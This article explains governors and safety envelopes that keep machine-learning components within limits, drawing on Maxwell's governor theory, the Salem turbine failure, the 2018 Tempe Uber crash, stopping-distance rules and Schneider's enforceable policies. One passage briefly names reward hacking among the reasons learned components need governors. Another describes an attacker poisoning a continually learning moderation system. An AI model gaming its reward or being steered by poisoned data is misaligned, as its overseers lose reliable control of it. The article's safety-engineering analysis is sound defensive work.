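# Governors and safety envelopes for machine-learning components

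## What a governor for a learned component is

A governor is a device that keeps a machine within set limits while something else drives it. The word comes from steam engineering, where a governor held an engine's speed nearly constant as the load changed. In systems that use machine learning, a governor is a separate, simpler component that sits between a learned component and the rest of the system. It passes on the learned component's output only while that output, or the action it leads to, stays within limits set by the designers. Engineers can rarely show that a neural network will always be right, but they can sometimes show that a governor will keep its errors from reaching, for example, a vehicle's brakes.

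A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier or a neural-network controller. In a driverless car, for example, a camera, a classifier, a governor, a planner and the brakes might be connected in that order. The classifier is the learned component. It labels what lies ahead in each camera picture ("pedestrian", "bicycle", "empty road") and gives each label a confidence score. The planner uses the labels to decide whether to carry on, slow down or stop, and commands the brakes. The planner is the car's executive control, the part of a system that decides what to do and commands the actuators, which are the parts that physically move something. The governor sits between the classifier and the planner. Designers can also put one between the planner and the brakes, where it checks commands instead of labels.

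The governor contains a monitor, which detects breaches of the limits. A monitor on its own can write to a log or sound a warning, but it cannot intervene. The envelope is the set of outputs, actions or system states that the governor permits, for example "only labels with a confidence above 0.9". The fallback is the action or simpler controller that the governor uses when it blocks the learned output. For the car, the fallback might be to slow down and prepare to stop.

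Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out at dusk and the classifier outputs "empty road". Safety engineers distinguish the fault, the error and the failure. The fault is the cause, perhaps a shortage of dusk pictures in the training data. The error is the false label inside the system, and the failure is the wrong behaviour of the whole system, which here means the car drives on. A governor is meant to keep the error from becoming a failure, but it does not correct the fault. Its monitor can miss the error by letting the false label through, or raise a false alarm by blocking a correct label and making the car brake unnecessarily.

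The literature uses several sets of terms for this. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on robots whose software changes over time, repeats an earlier survey's distinction between runtime verification, which detects violations after the fact, and runtime enforcement, which blocks, edits or replays unsafe actions. A governor is a form of runtime enforcement. The wider engineering practice is called runtime assurance, which means keeping an unverified component safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024), at NASA, describe one form of it, the Simplex architecture, as an emerging way to admit machine-learning software into aircraft.

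ASTM's standard *F3269-21* (2021) covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. Its "safety monitor" watches a complex function or that function's effect on the aircraft. If the function works incorrectly or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the safety monitor disengages it and starts a "recovery function". In the terms used above, the safety monitor is a whole governor, because it intervenes, and the recovery function is a fallback. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also requires runtime assurance to have a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone does not qualify.

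### How a flyball governor holds an engine's speed

James Watt fitted his governor to the steam engine in 1788, adapting a device that millers already used. The engine's shaft turns an upright spindle, and two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. If a factory disconnects one of its machines, the engine has less to drive, so it speeds up and spins the spindle faster. The balls swing outwards and up, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. Less steam reaches the engine, and it slows again. When the load rises, the reverse happens. The device controls speed without turning it into a number, because the position of the balls is the measurement and the same arms work the valve.

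In *On Governors* (1868), James Clerk Maxwell set out the mathematics of governors. He studied whether a machine returns to the same speed after a disturbance and whether its speed settles at all.

On the return to speed, Maxwell separated what he called moderators from governors proper. A moderator adds resistance in proportion to the excess speed. Write V for the normal speed, P for the driving power, R for the ordinary resistance and F for the strength of the correction. The added resistance is F × (speed − V), and once the machine has reached a steady rate the forces balance, which gives

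speed = V + (P − R) / F.

So if the driving power goes up, the machine runs permanently faster. A larger F reduces the excess speed but doesn't eliminate it. Watt's device belongs in this class. In a true governor, by Maxwell's definition, the excess speed pushes a separate moving piece, which keeps tightening a brake while the speed is above V and loosening it while the speed is below V. The piece can come to rest only when the speed is back at V.

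Settling down is harder, because a strong correction can overshoot. Maxwell sorted the possible aftermaths of a disturbance into four kinds: it can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing back and forth ever more widely, or swing less and less. Only the two that shrink are tolerable. For a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments, he derived the exact condition:

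(F/M + Y/B) × (Y/B) > G/B.

Here M is the inertia of the machine, B is the inertia of the moving piece, F is the force that each unit of excess speed produces, Y is the viscous drag on the piece, and G is the braking resistance that each unit of the piece's travel applies. The inequality fails if the brake is powerful enough, because that makes G large, but increasing Y can restore it. Consistent with this, when Jenkin's instrument was adjusted to regulate more and more rapidly, it eventually broke into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion", with the main shaft jerking along. The remedy was to hang a weight in a thick liquid, which adds drag.

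A software governor can have a related problem. If it hands control to a fallback as soon as it detects trouble and takes the fallback out of control as soon as the trouble clears, the car may brake and release repeatedly. Adding a governor changes the behaviour of the whole machine, so designers have to analyse the governor and the machine together.

### Where the analogy breaks

The comparison is partly right. A flyball governor is a simple mechanism that restrains a much more powerful one without needing a model of the boiler. A governor for a neural network is attractive for the same reason, since it can limit the output of the network without anyone having to understand its millions of weights.

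But a flyball governor acts all the time, adjusting the valve for every small departure from the set speed. Most mechanisms that engineers call governors for learned components do nothing until the output crosses a limit, and then they block it. They work like an overspeed trip, a separate device that shuts off the steam when a turbine runs dangerously fast. Large turbines have both. The review procedure for nuclear plants in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) describes a speed governor that handles normal control and has fully cut off the steam at about 103 percent of rated speed, a mechanical trip at about 111 percent, and an electrical backup trip, on independent circuits, at about 112 percent.

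The difference matters because a device that works continuously tends to reveal its defects, whereas a trip can be broken for months before it is needed. H. L. Ornstein's *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (1995), a study for the same commission, gives the standard example. On 9 November 1991, staff at the Salem Unit 2 nuclear plant were running a monthly test of the turbine's mechanical protection. To keep the test from stopping the plant, an operator held a lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip and twelve other trip signals. This left three redundant solenoid valves (valves operated by an electric coil) to protect the turbine. A 1.5-second drop in oil pressure then triggered a reactor shutdown. All three valves failed, and the turbine reached 160 percent of its rated speed. Fragments broke through the casing, hydrogen exploded, and oil caught fire. Nobody was hurt, but the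 plant was out of service for six months.

Sludge and debris had jammed two valves of the same kind at the neighbouring Unit 1 a year earlier. Three copies of the valve had counted as three separate protections, although one condition could disable them all. The usual tests did not exercise the valves one at a time, so they could not reveal a single failed valve. The manufacturer had estimated the chance of a turbine throwing off fragments at between one in ten million and one in a million per turbine-year. Ornstein estimated from operating experience that destructive overspeed happens about once in a thousand turbine-years. That estimate is crude and rests on a single event, but it is at least a thousand times the manufacturer's figure.

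A more serious flaw in the analogy is that the governor in the car cannot directly measure whether a label is true. A flyball governor responds directly to the shaft's speed, which throws the balls outwards. When the classifier outputs "empty road", the governor has only the label, a confidence score and perhaps the last few labels, none of which establishes that the road is empty. If the designers had a cheap and reliable instrument for telling whether the road was empty, they would hardly need the classifier. The governor therefore has to check a stand-in for the truth, such as the confidence score, agreement between successive pictures, or the reading of another sensor. Any stand-in will leave some false labels inside the envelope, since "empty road" is a permitted output.

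The analogy to a governor is close where the dangerous quantity is physical and a sensor can measure it, as with the force of a robot arm or the distance to a wall. It is much looser for a classifier, which is a reason to limit a car's actions where possible, and not only its classifier's labels.

### Luckcuck's recipe

Matt Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, applied the word "governor" to machine learning, citing Maxwell's paper. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what software should do and checking that it does so. Luckcuck collects five "recipes" for applying them to autonomous systems, the second of which is for controlling machine learning. He recommends this recipe for any component, such as a vision classifier, whose wrong output could lead the executive control to make a decision that ends in failure.

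The recipe first pairs the machine-learning component with a governor that keeps the component's output within a correct operating envelope. It then requires designers to separate the component from the system's executive control and give it no direct link to actuation. In the car, the classifier may supply labels but may not decide to brake, and no wire runs from it to the brakes.

Luckcuck's first recipe, in which explicit, rule-based software makes the executive decisions, helps explain the separation. A verification tool can examine the rules and prove, for example, that the planner brakes for every pedestrian in its record. The proof assumes that the record is correct, so if the record wrongly shows an empty road, a verified planner will still drive on. Separation keeps the part that is hard to verify in one place, with a single output for the governor to check. *Towards Safe World Models*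 similarly argues for a separate barrier at the point of action, because a planner and the learned model it relies on may share the same error.

Luckcuck calls it crucial that the architecture let the governor stop a wrong decision from spreading to the rest of the system. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which components publish messages on named channels and other components subscribe to them. A monitor that only subscribes to the classifier's channel receives each false label at about the same time as the planner, so it cannot keep the label from reaching the planner. ROSMonitoring, one of the tools Luckcuck points to, can intercept messages and drop those that violate a formal specification. This works only if the planner no longer receives messages from the classifier's original channel.

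A governor's limits can be simple, such as a minimum confidence score, or they can track the output over time, as in Luckcuck's rule for a classifier that wavers between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Luckcuck prefers governors with a formal specification, because with an ordinary software monitor, the monitor has to be verified instead.

Luckcuck gives three reasons why a learned component needs a governor, which he draws from the safety researchers Koopman and Wagner. The component can over-fit, matching its training data so closely that it becomes unreliable on real-world data. It can encounter special cases that the training data did not contain, which Luckcuck calls black swan events. It can also engage in reward hacking, where it exploits a badly specified reward function and collects reward for unsafe actions or predictions.

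These three reasons do not apply equally to the car. Reward hacking is mainly a concern for controllers that learn by trial and reward, and less so for a classifier that learns from labelled pictures. Over-fitting often shows up when developers test on pictures they held back from training. The unseen case is the strongest reason, because no test set can contain what nobody thought of, but it also weakens the case for some governors. Designers who failed to foresee a situation when gathering training data may fail again when writing the envelope. A limit such as "never drive faster than the car can stop in the clear distance ahead" is less vulnerable to this problem than a list of suspicious labels, provided that something other than the classifier measures the distance.

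Luckcuck's recipe is engineering advice from a position paper. He draws it from published examples and leaves implementation to future work, so the paper includes no figures on how many failures a governor prevents.

### What the barrier needs

Some rules do not suit a governor at all. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which deals with software agents, proposes a test for whether a rule is a strong candidate for enforcement in operation: the event must be observable before it takes effect, the rule must be definite enough to decide, the intervention must be tolerable, and a later review must come too late. The test carries over to the car fairly well. It leaves out the shared breakdown that wrecked the turbine at Salem, and it takes for granted that there is something safe to do instead. With those added, a governor can stop a wrong output from causing a failure under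 six conditions:

- Every route from the learned component to the actuators passes through the governor, during tests and maintenance as well as in normal running.
- The wrong output, or the dangerous action it leads to, differs from acceptable ones in something the monitor can measure.
- The envelope excludes what would cause harm and still leaves the system room to do its work.
- A fallback that is safe in the present situation is available whenever the governor blocks the learned output.
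- The monitor detects the breach, and the fallback takes effect, before the harm occurs.
- No common cause, meaning one condition such as fog or a shared sensor, defeats both the learned component and its governor.

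## Tracing how a wrong classification becomes a failure

Designers cannot place a governor well until they know which wrong outputs matter and how each one reaches the actuators. Their first task is to trace each wrong output the learned component could produce through the system to the harm it could cause, and mark where something could intercept it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could do harm, as the first step of a safety assessment.

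### From the label to the brakes

Engineers often start with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They combine each quantity in the system with guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to generate deviations, then look for the causes and consequences of each. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to systems with learned parts, using an underwater robot as its example. Combining "no" with the attribute "action" gives the deviation "no action", and the hazard is that the current pushes the idle robot off course. One cause is a sensor that delivers no data, which a second perception component with an acoustic sensor could mitigate. Misclassification is one possible cause of the robot crashing into an obstacle.

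For the driverless car, the same exercise shows that a label can be missing when someone is there, present when nobody is there, of the wrong kind, late, or unstable from one picture to the next. For each of these errors, the engineers ask which components read the label, what those components do with it, and which command results.

The distinction between fault, error and failure is useful here because it applies at every boundary between components. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains that a component fails when an error reaches its output, and that this failure acts as an external fault on the component that receives the output. In the car, the classifier fails when it outputs "empty road" with a pedestrian ahead. This puts an error into the planner's record of the road. The planner then fails by sending no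 braking command, and the car fails by driving on. A governor would check a label, a predicted path or a command, depending on the boundary where it is placed.

Faults can also lie dormant. A shortage of dusk pictures in the training data has no effect at noon, so months of trouble-free daytime driving are weak evidence that the classifier works at dusk.

### Why many wrong labels do no harm

Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error does so depends on the system's structure, especially its redundancy, and on its behaviour. Designers may have added a component to contain the error, or the system may happen to include one that does the same job. The system may also never use the false information, or may overwrite it in time. For example, if the classifier mislabels one picture and gets the next one right, the correction may arrive before the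 planner acts.

A wrong label can also lead to the right action. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) measured how often a change in detection affects a braking decision. They ran one object detector on driving footage at a low and a high image resolution and passed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller. The controller places each detected object on the road and keeps those that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide. It calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 2 metres behind the most pressing one, then chooses between keeping speed, decelerating and braking hard. A difference in detections has an effect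 only if it changes that choice. The higher resolution changed the braking score in 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8 percent.

That is not the share of errors that matter, because in many frames the two resolutions may have produced the same detections. The set also contained no frames from night or rain. Across the datasets and controllers that Cong and Luong tried, the higher resolution worsened the score in 34 to 62 percent of the cases where it changed the score. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software wrongly placed the bus inside the corridor and the controller braked hard unnecessarily. The same change in detections could also help one planner and harm another, so engineers who replace the planner have to redo the trace.

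In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared the output of three detection systems with reference annotations on two driving datasets and graded the severity of each error. For each missed object, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the object was undetected. For each phantom object, they calculated how much speed the car would have lost by braking for it. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

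The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the study covers missed and phantom objects but not wrong labels as such. Its collision check also ignores lanes, which exaggerates the danger. On one dataset, roughly 90 percent of the missed cars that scored as critical were off the test car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues suggest using the scores to pick out cases for closer study, and say the scores cannot certify safety. But the study does show that a mild error can become serious if it lasts. One phantom object persisted for 19 seconds. It never required more than moderate braking, but the lost speed added up to about 26 km/h.

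Whether a wrong output causes harm therefore depends on both the output and the situation. Sharifi and colleagues call the border between safe and unsafe combinations the hazard boundary, and suggest building monitors from it. They argue that HAZOP and similar expert methods cannot find every hazard, because components interact in complex ways and learned components are opaque. Their method searches for the boundary in a driving simulator. It keeps one population of driving scenarios and another of classifier behaviours, pairs members of the two, simulates each pair and scores how close it is to the boundary. It then breeds new scenarios and behaviours from the best ones. In their tests, it found more distinct regions of the boundary than a random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm did. They treat the boundary as probabilistic, partly because the simulator moves pedestrians at random.

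Engineers still have to define what counts as a violation in such a search, for example coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front, so the search supplements the expert analysis.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

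The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence of labels for the woman. The first came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
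| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and it reported no sensor failures. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and because of two design rules, its changing labels led to false predictions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history (its earlier positions), so it could not determine where the object was heading. It also treated every "other" object as static and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label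 lasted for a moment, the software assumed the object would travel along its lane. It did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

A correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's designers had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the software's possible goals for pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured speed and direction, and only while it kept detecting that person and labeling them a pedestrian.

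At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the supposedly static object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

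When the delay ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The system sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that removing the one-second delay, with no other change, would not have let the car stop in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres to go. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/(2d), which here is about 8.5 m/s². Uber's system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds just to reach maximum braking.

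### What a governor could have done at each link

**The classifier's output.** A governor checking this output would have received a label that changed at least six times in under five seconds. It could not have identified the object as a pedestrian, but it could have rejected the unstable label, for instance after a time limit, and slowed the car. The car was about 70 metres away 3.8 seconds before impact. The National Academies recommend a similar response when the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object, whereas Uber's rule for "other" objects did nearly the opposite.

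A governor at the prediction stage could have compared each predicted path with the object's measured positions. Someone walking across several lanes is neither static nor travelling along a lane, however the system labels her. The governor could have rejected the prediction and extrapolated from the woman's recent movement instead, provided that some component kept her earlier positions when the label changed.

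After the crash, Uber made that change to its tracking and added jaywalking as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the revised software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. The simulation used all the revisions at once, so it does not show how much the retained history contributed.

A governor between the planner and the brakes could have ignored labels and checked only that the planned movement let the car stop before reaching anything in its lane. But the woman entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required braking immediately at almost 7 m/s². To act earlier, the governor would also have had to check for objects moving towards the lane.

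**The emergency logic.** Action suppression was itself a kind of governor, since it held back commands that might have been too violent, but in this case it held back the correct one. Its limits were set to prevent needless braking, without accounting for the danger of not braking, and its fallback was an operator who was not watching the road. A governor that prioritized an imminent collision could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and made the crash less severe. Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and raised the jerk limit (how quickly braking can build up) to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

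The Volvo's factory-installed City Safety system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically, without using labels from Uber's software. But it switched off whenever Uber's system took control. According to the NTSB, the two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank braking commands from two sources.

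Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with City Safety switched on. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down was enough to avoid her because it gave her time to walk clear. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo assumed ideal sensors. The function for pedestrians and cyclists also worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph during most of the approach. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, physically tested the same model at the correct speed, the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so the obstacles were solvable.

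The last barrier was the operator. She had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's group had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before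 the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

The Board does not mention misclassification in its statement of probable cause, but in a separate finding it criticises Uber for not managing that risk. An engineer can accept the Board's conclusion and still consider the operator a weak barrier, because the Board says people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

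### Routes around the governor

Luckcuck's rule against linking a learned component directly to actuation deals with the most obvious bypass, but indirect routes are easier to forget. In the Uber software, the classifier could affect the brakes through the label it sent to the planner, and also because each change of label made the tracking software drop the woman's history. Suppose the engineers had put a governor between the classifier and the planner that held back each new label until it settled. The planner would have received a steady label, perhaps "vehicle", but still a false path, because each change in the raw label would still have erased the tracking history.

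A diagram of the data flow makes such routes easier to find. The engineers draw a node for every component and every data store, and an arrow wherever one affects another. Data stores need their own nodes because a false label can remain in a map or a tracking record and affect the planner later. The engineers then delete the governor. If any chain of arrows still leads from the learned component to an actuator, a wrong output can bypass the governor. In graph theory, a node whose removal separates two others is called a cut, and a governor has to be one. If there are several governors, the engineers delete them all together.

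It also helps to work backwards by listing everything that can command the brakes, then everything each command depends on. Engineers have to repeat this for every operating mode. City Safety, which protected the Volvo in manual driving, was absent in automated driving, much as the overspeed trip at Salem was absent during the monthly test. The diagram shows where an error could get through, but how often one does has to be estimated separately.

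For the driverless car, part of the finished trace might look like this:

| Wrong output | Consequence | Point of interception |
|---|---|---|
| "Empty road" with a pedestrian ahead | No braking command | Before the brakes, using a separate distance sensor |
| "Other" for a person walking | Software predicts a static object | At the prediction, using measured positions |
| Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Software drops the tracking history | At the classifier's output, before both the tracker and the planner |
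| "Bicycle" for a person crossing on foot | Software predicts travel along the lane | At the prediction, using recent sideways movement |
| "Pedestrian" where nobody is present | Needless hard braking | Before the planner, using a second sensor |
| "Pedestrian" for an animal in the road | Car stops, as it should | None needed |

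## Setting the limits the governor enforces

After designers trace a wrong output to the points where a governor could intercept it, they must decide what the governor will permit there. The limit must be simple enough for a small piece of software to check.

### What to limit

Designers can put limits on the learned component's raw output, the action the system is about to take, the system's physical state, or the inputs for which they trust the component.

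Output limits are the easiest to enforce because the governor needs only the output itself, and it can act before any other component uses that output. They catch clearly impossible outputs, such as a pedestrian who moves forty metres from one picture to the next. They are poor at catching errors that look normal, such as "empty road" when the road is not empty.

A limit on the action also covers bad commands unrelated to the classifier, such as those caused by a bug in the planner. It is also the easiest kind of limit to guarantee. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran on the cooling plants of two sites. Its commands had to meet 59 limits, and later sensor readings had to meet another 24. The team could guarantee the limits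 on commands because the software never sent a command that broke one. They could only predict whether the sensor readings would comply, since those also depended on factors such as the weather.

Whether a command is safe depends on the situation. Gentle acceleration is safe on a clear motorway but dangerous behind a stopped lorry, so the governor has to check the state of the system. A state limit, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead at each speed, restricts the conditions that lead most directly to harm, and it applies whatever label the classifier outputs. Enforcing it requires reliable sensors and a model of how the system moves.

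Input limits suit designers who cannot recognise a wrong output but know the conditions in which they tested the component. For example, they might let a classifier trained on daylight pictures operate only above a certain light level. The governor then blocks many labels that would have been right, and it still passes wrong labels for pictures that resemble the training pictures.

### Safe sets and invariant sets

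To set a state limit, designers first choose the numbers that describe the system. For a car approaching an obstacle, speed and distance are enough. The safe set contains every state in which no harm is happening, which here means every state where the distance is greater than zero.

The set of states in which the car has touched nothing is no use as a limit, because a governor that enforced only that would detect no breach until a collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 24 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary lorry. It takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 6 m/s². The car is still in the safe set, but it covers 12 metres before the brakes act and cannot stop in the remaining 38, so it hits the lorry at about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

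The governor needs a smaller set within the safe set, from which the system can always stay safe. Write f(x, u) for the state that follows state x under action u. Control theorists call a set C controlled invariant if, for every x in C, at least one available action u keeps f(x, u) in C. A system that starts in C can stay there indefinitely if it takes the right action at each step. The governor's limit must therefore lie inside C, and the governor must refuse any action that would take the system out of C. Some designs do this with a control barrier function, a formula that turns the boundary of the set into a condition on each command.

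Luo and colleagues met the same problem in equipment that doesn't move. To protect the chillers, the machines that cool the water, one of the plant's limits allowed them to switch on and off at most once every two hours. Before turning a chiller off, the controller would have had to predict whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, even if the water was at the right temperature at that moment. Most of its other actions required predicting only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The team used fixed rules instead of the learned model to set the number of running chillers.

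### The stopping rule

For the car, designers can work out an invariant set by hand. Let v be the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration once they do, and d the length of road ahead that is known to be clear. During the delay the car travels v·t. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). To stop in time it must satisfy

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

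Once the car is braking, each metre it travels reduces both the clear road ahead and the remaining braking distance by a metre. A car that meets the rule when the governor intervenes therefore continues to have enough room until it stops, as long as nothing enters the clear stretch.

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad).

With 60 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the maximum speed is −3 + √729 = 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. The car travels 12 metres during the delay and 48 metres while braking. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

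| Clear view (m) | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 6 | 24.0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 6 | 16.2 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 6 | 35.1 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 6 | 21.5 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 6 | 19.3 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 3 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 8 | 27.2 |

Halving the view lowers the top speed by about a third and halving the braking lowers it by about a quarter, but doubling the delay lowers it by only a tenth. Delay matters more when the view is short. With 10 metres of clear road, doubling the delay from 0.5 to 1 second cuts the top speed by more than a fifth, from 8.4 to 6.5 m/s.

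The delay has to include the time the sensor takes, the interval between the governor's checks, and the time the brakes take to reach full force. If braking builds up steadily over T seconds, the build-up adds about as much stopping distance as a delay of T/2. Uber's test car in Tempe took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so the build-up alone was equivalent to a delay of about 0.7 seconds.

The value of d also needs care, because the sensor may have reported nothing on a stretch of road only because it cannot see it. Some designers therefore derive the speed limit from the range at which lidar can reliably detect an obstacle. The rule also assumes that nothing moves into the clear stretch, but the woman in Tempe did so from the side.

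If the obstacle is a moving car, the rule changes. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, describes the version in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published model for self-driving cars. A car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop without hitting it, even if that car brakes as hard as is physically possible. In its simplest form, with w for the speed of the car in front and b for its hardest braking, the rule is

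v·t + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) ≤ gap.

If both cars are travelling at 24 m/s and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 12 + 48 − 36 = 24 metres. If the designers had assumed that the car in front could brake at only 6 m/s², they would have calculated a gap of 12 metres, which is too short. According to Manheim, it is possible to prove that vehicles that all keep to the RSS rules will never collide. The proof depends on every vehicle keeping to the rules and on the numbers in them being right.

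### Which rules a governor can enforce

There are rules that a governor cannot enforce if it only watches events as they happen. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some definite bad thing never happens. For a rule to be a safety property, it must be possible to judge each run of the program on its own. Any breach must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can make up for it.

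Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program when its next step would be to send a message.

One rule that fails the test is that a customer who has paid will eventually receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the service might still come, so the monitor can never establish a breach. Halting the seller's program wouldn't help either. For a car, a monitor can enforce "never exceed the speed given by the stopping rule" but not "always reach the destination in the end". It also can't enforce "detect pedestrians in dark coats as often as those in light ones", because that rule describes many journeys and no single journey can break it.

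Adding a deadline often turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property, but Schneider found that his monitors cannot enforce every such property. They can stop the program but cannot stop time, so they cannot enforce a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, even though that rule is a safety property. They can enforce it if it counts program steps instead of seconds.

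A moving car has a similar problem, since stopping its software does not stop the car. "Never touch an obstacle" is a safety property, but by the time a collision is imminent, the governor can no longer prevent it. The stopping rule replaces this property with a limit on speed, which the governor can still control.

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that halt programs. Later theorists proved that a monitor can enforce some further rules if it can also insert its own actions and suppress the program's. A governor with a fallback can do both, but some events remain outside its control.

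### Limits that people revise

A provable envelope such as RSS requires designers to know fully how the system behaves, which they don't for something like a financial market. Exchanges instead use circuit breakers, which cap how far a price may move. A circuit breaker needs no model of the market, but for the same reason it offers much weaker assurance. As evidence, Manheim cites known abuses that continue despite circuit breakers. One is momentum ignition, in which a trading program sets off a price movement to profit from the reaction.

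Manheim proposes dynamic safety envelopes as a compromise between speed and human oversight. He argues that machine-learning systems need oversight because adversaries can fool them and because they do not detect when their circumstances change. But they are useful largely because they act faster than people can, and having a person approve each decision would remove that advantage. Under his proposal, the system acts freely within the current limits. Automated tools monitor the situation, and people adjust the limits as the situation changes, at a pace they can manage.

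Manheim's example is software that automatically bans accounts for spreading propaganda and keeps learning from live data. An attacker could write messages that train it to ban accounts the attacker chooses. A statistical test could detect sudden changes in the suspected accounts' behaviour and either pause the software for review or keep the new data out of its training until someone has checked it. Another limit could restrict which types of account the software may suspend without a person's approval. Manheim adds that a regulator or an industry body could set such limits instead of the operator.

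He calls this a stopgap and wrote that, as far as he knew, no such system existed, so he had no trial results. An obvious way around the statistical test is to change behaviour slowly. The old limits also stay in force between the change and the review. The idea therefore looks better suited to decisions that someone can reverse, such as banning an account, than to a car's decision to keep going. It could still supplement the car's stopping rule. For example, an operator could lower the assumed braking figure for a whole city when snow is forecast.

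### Envelopes drawn around the inputs

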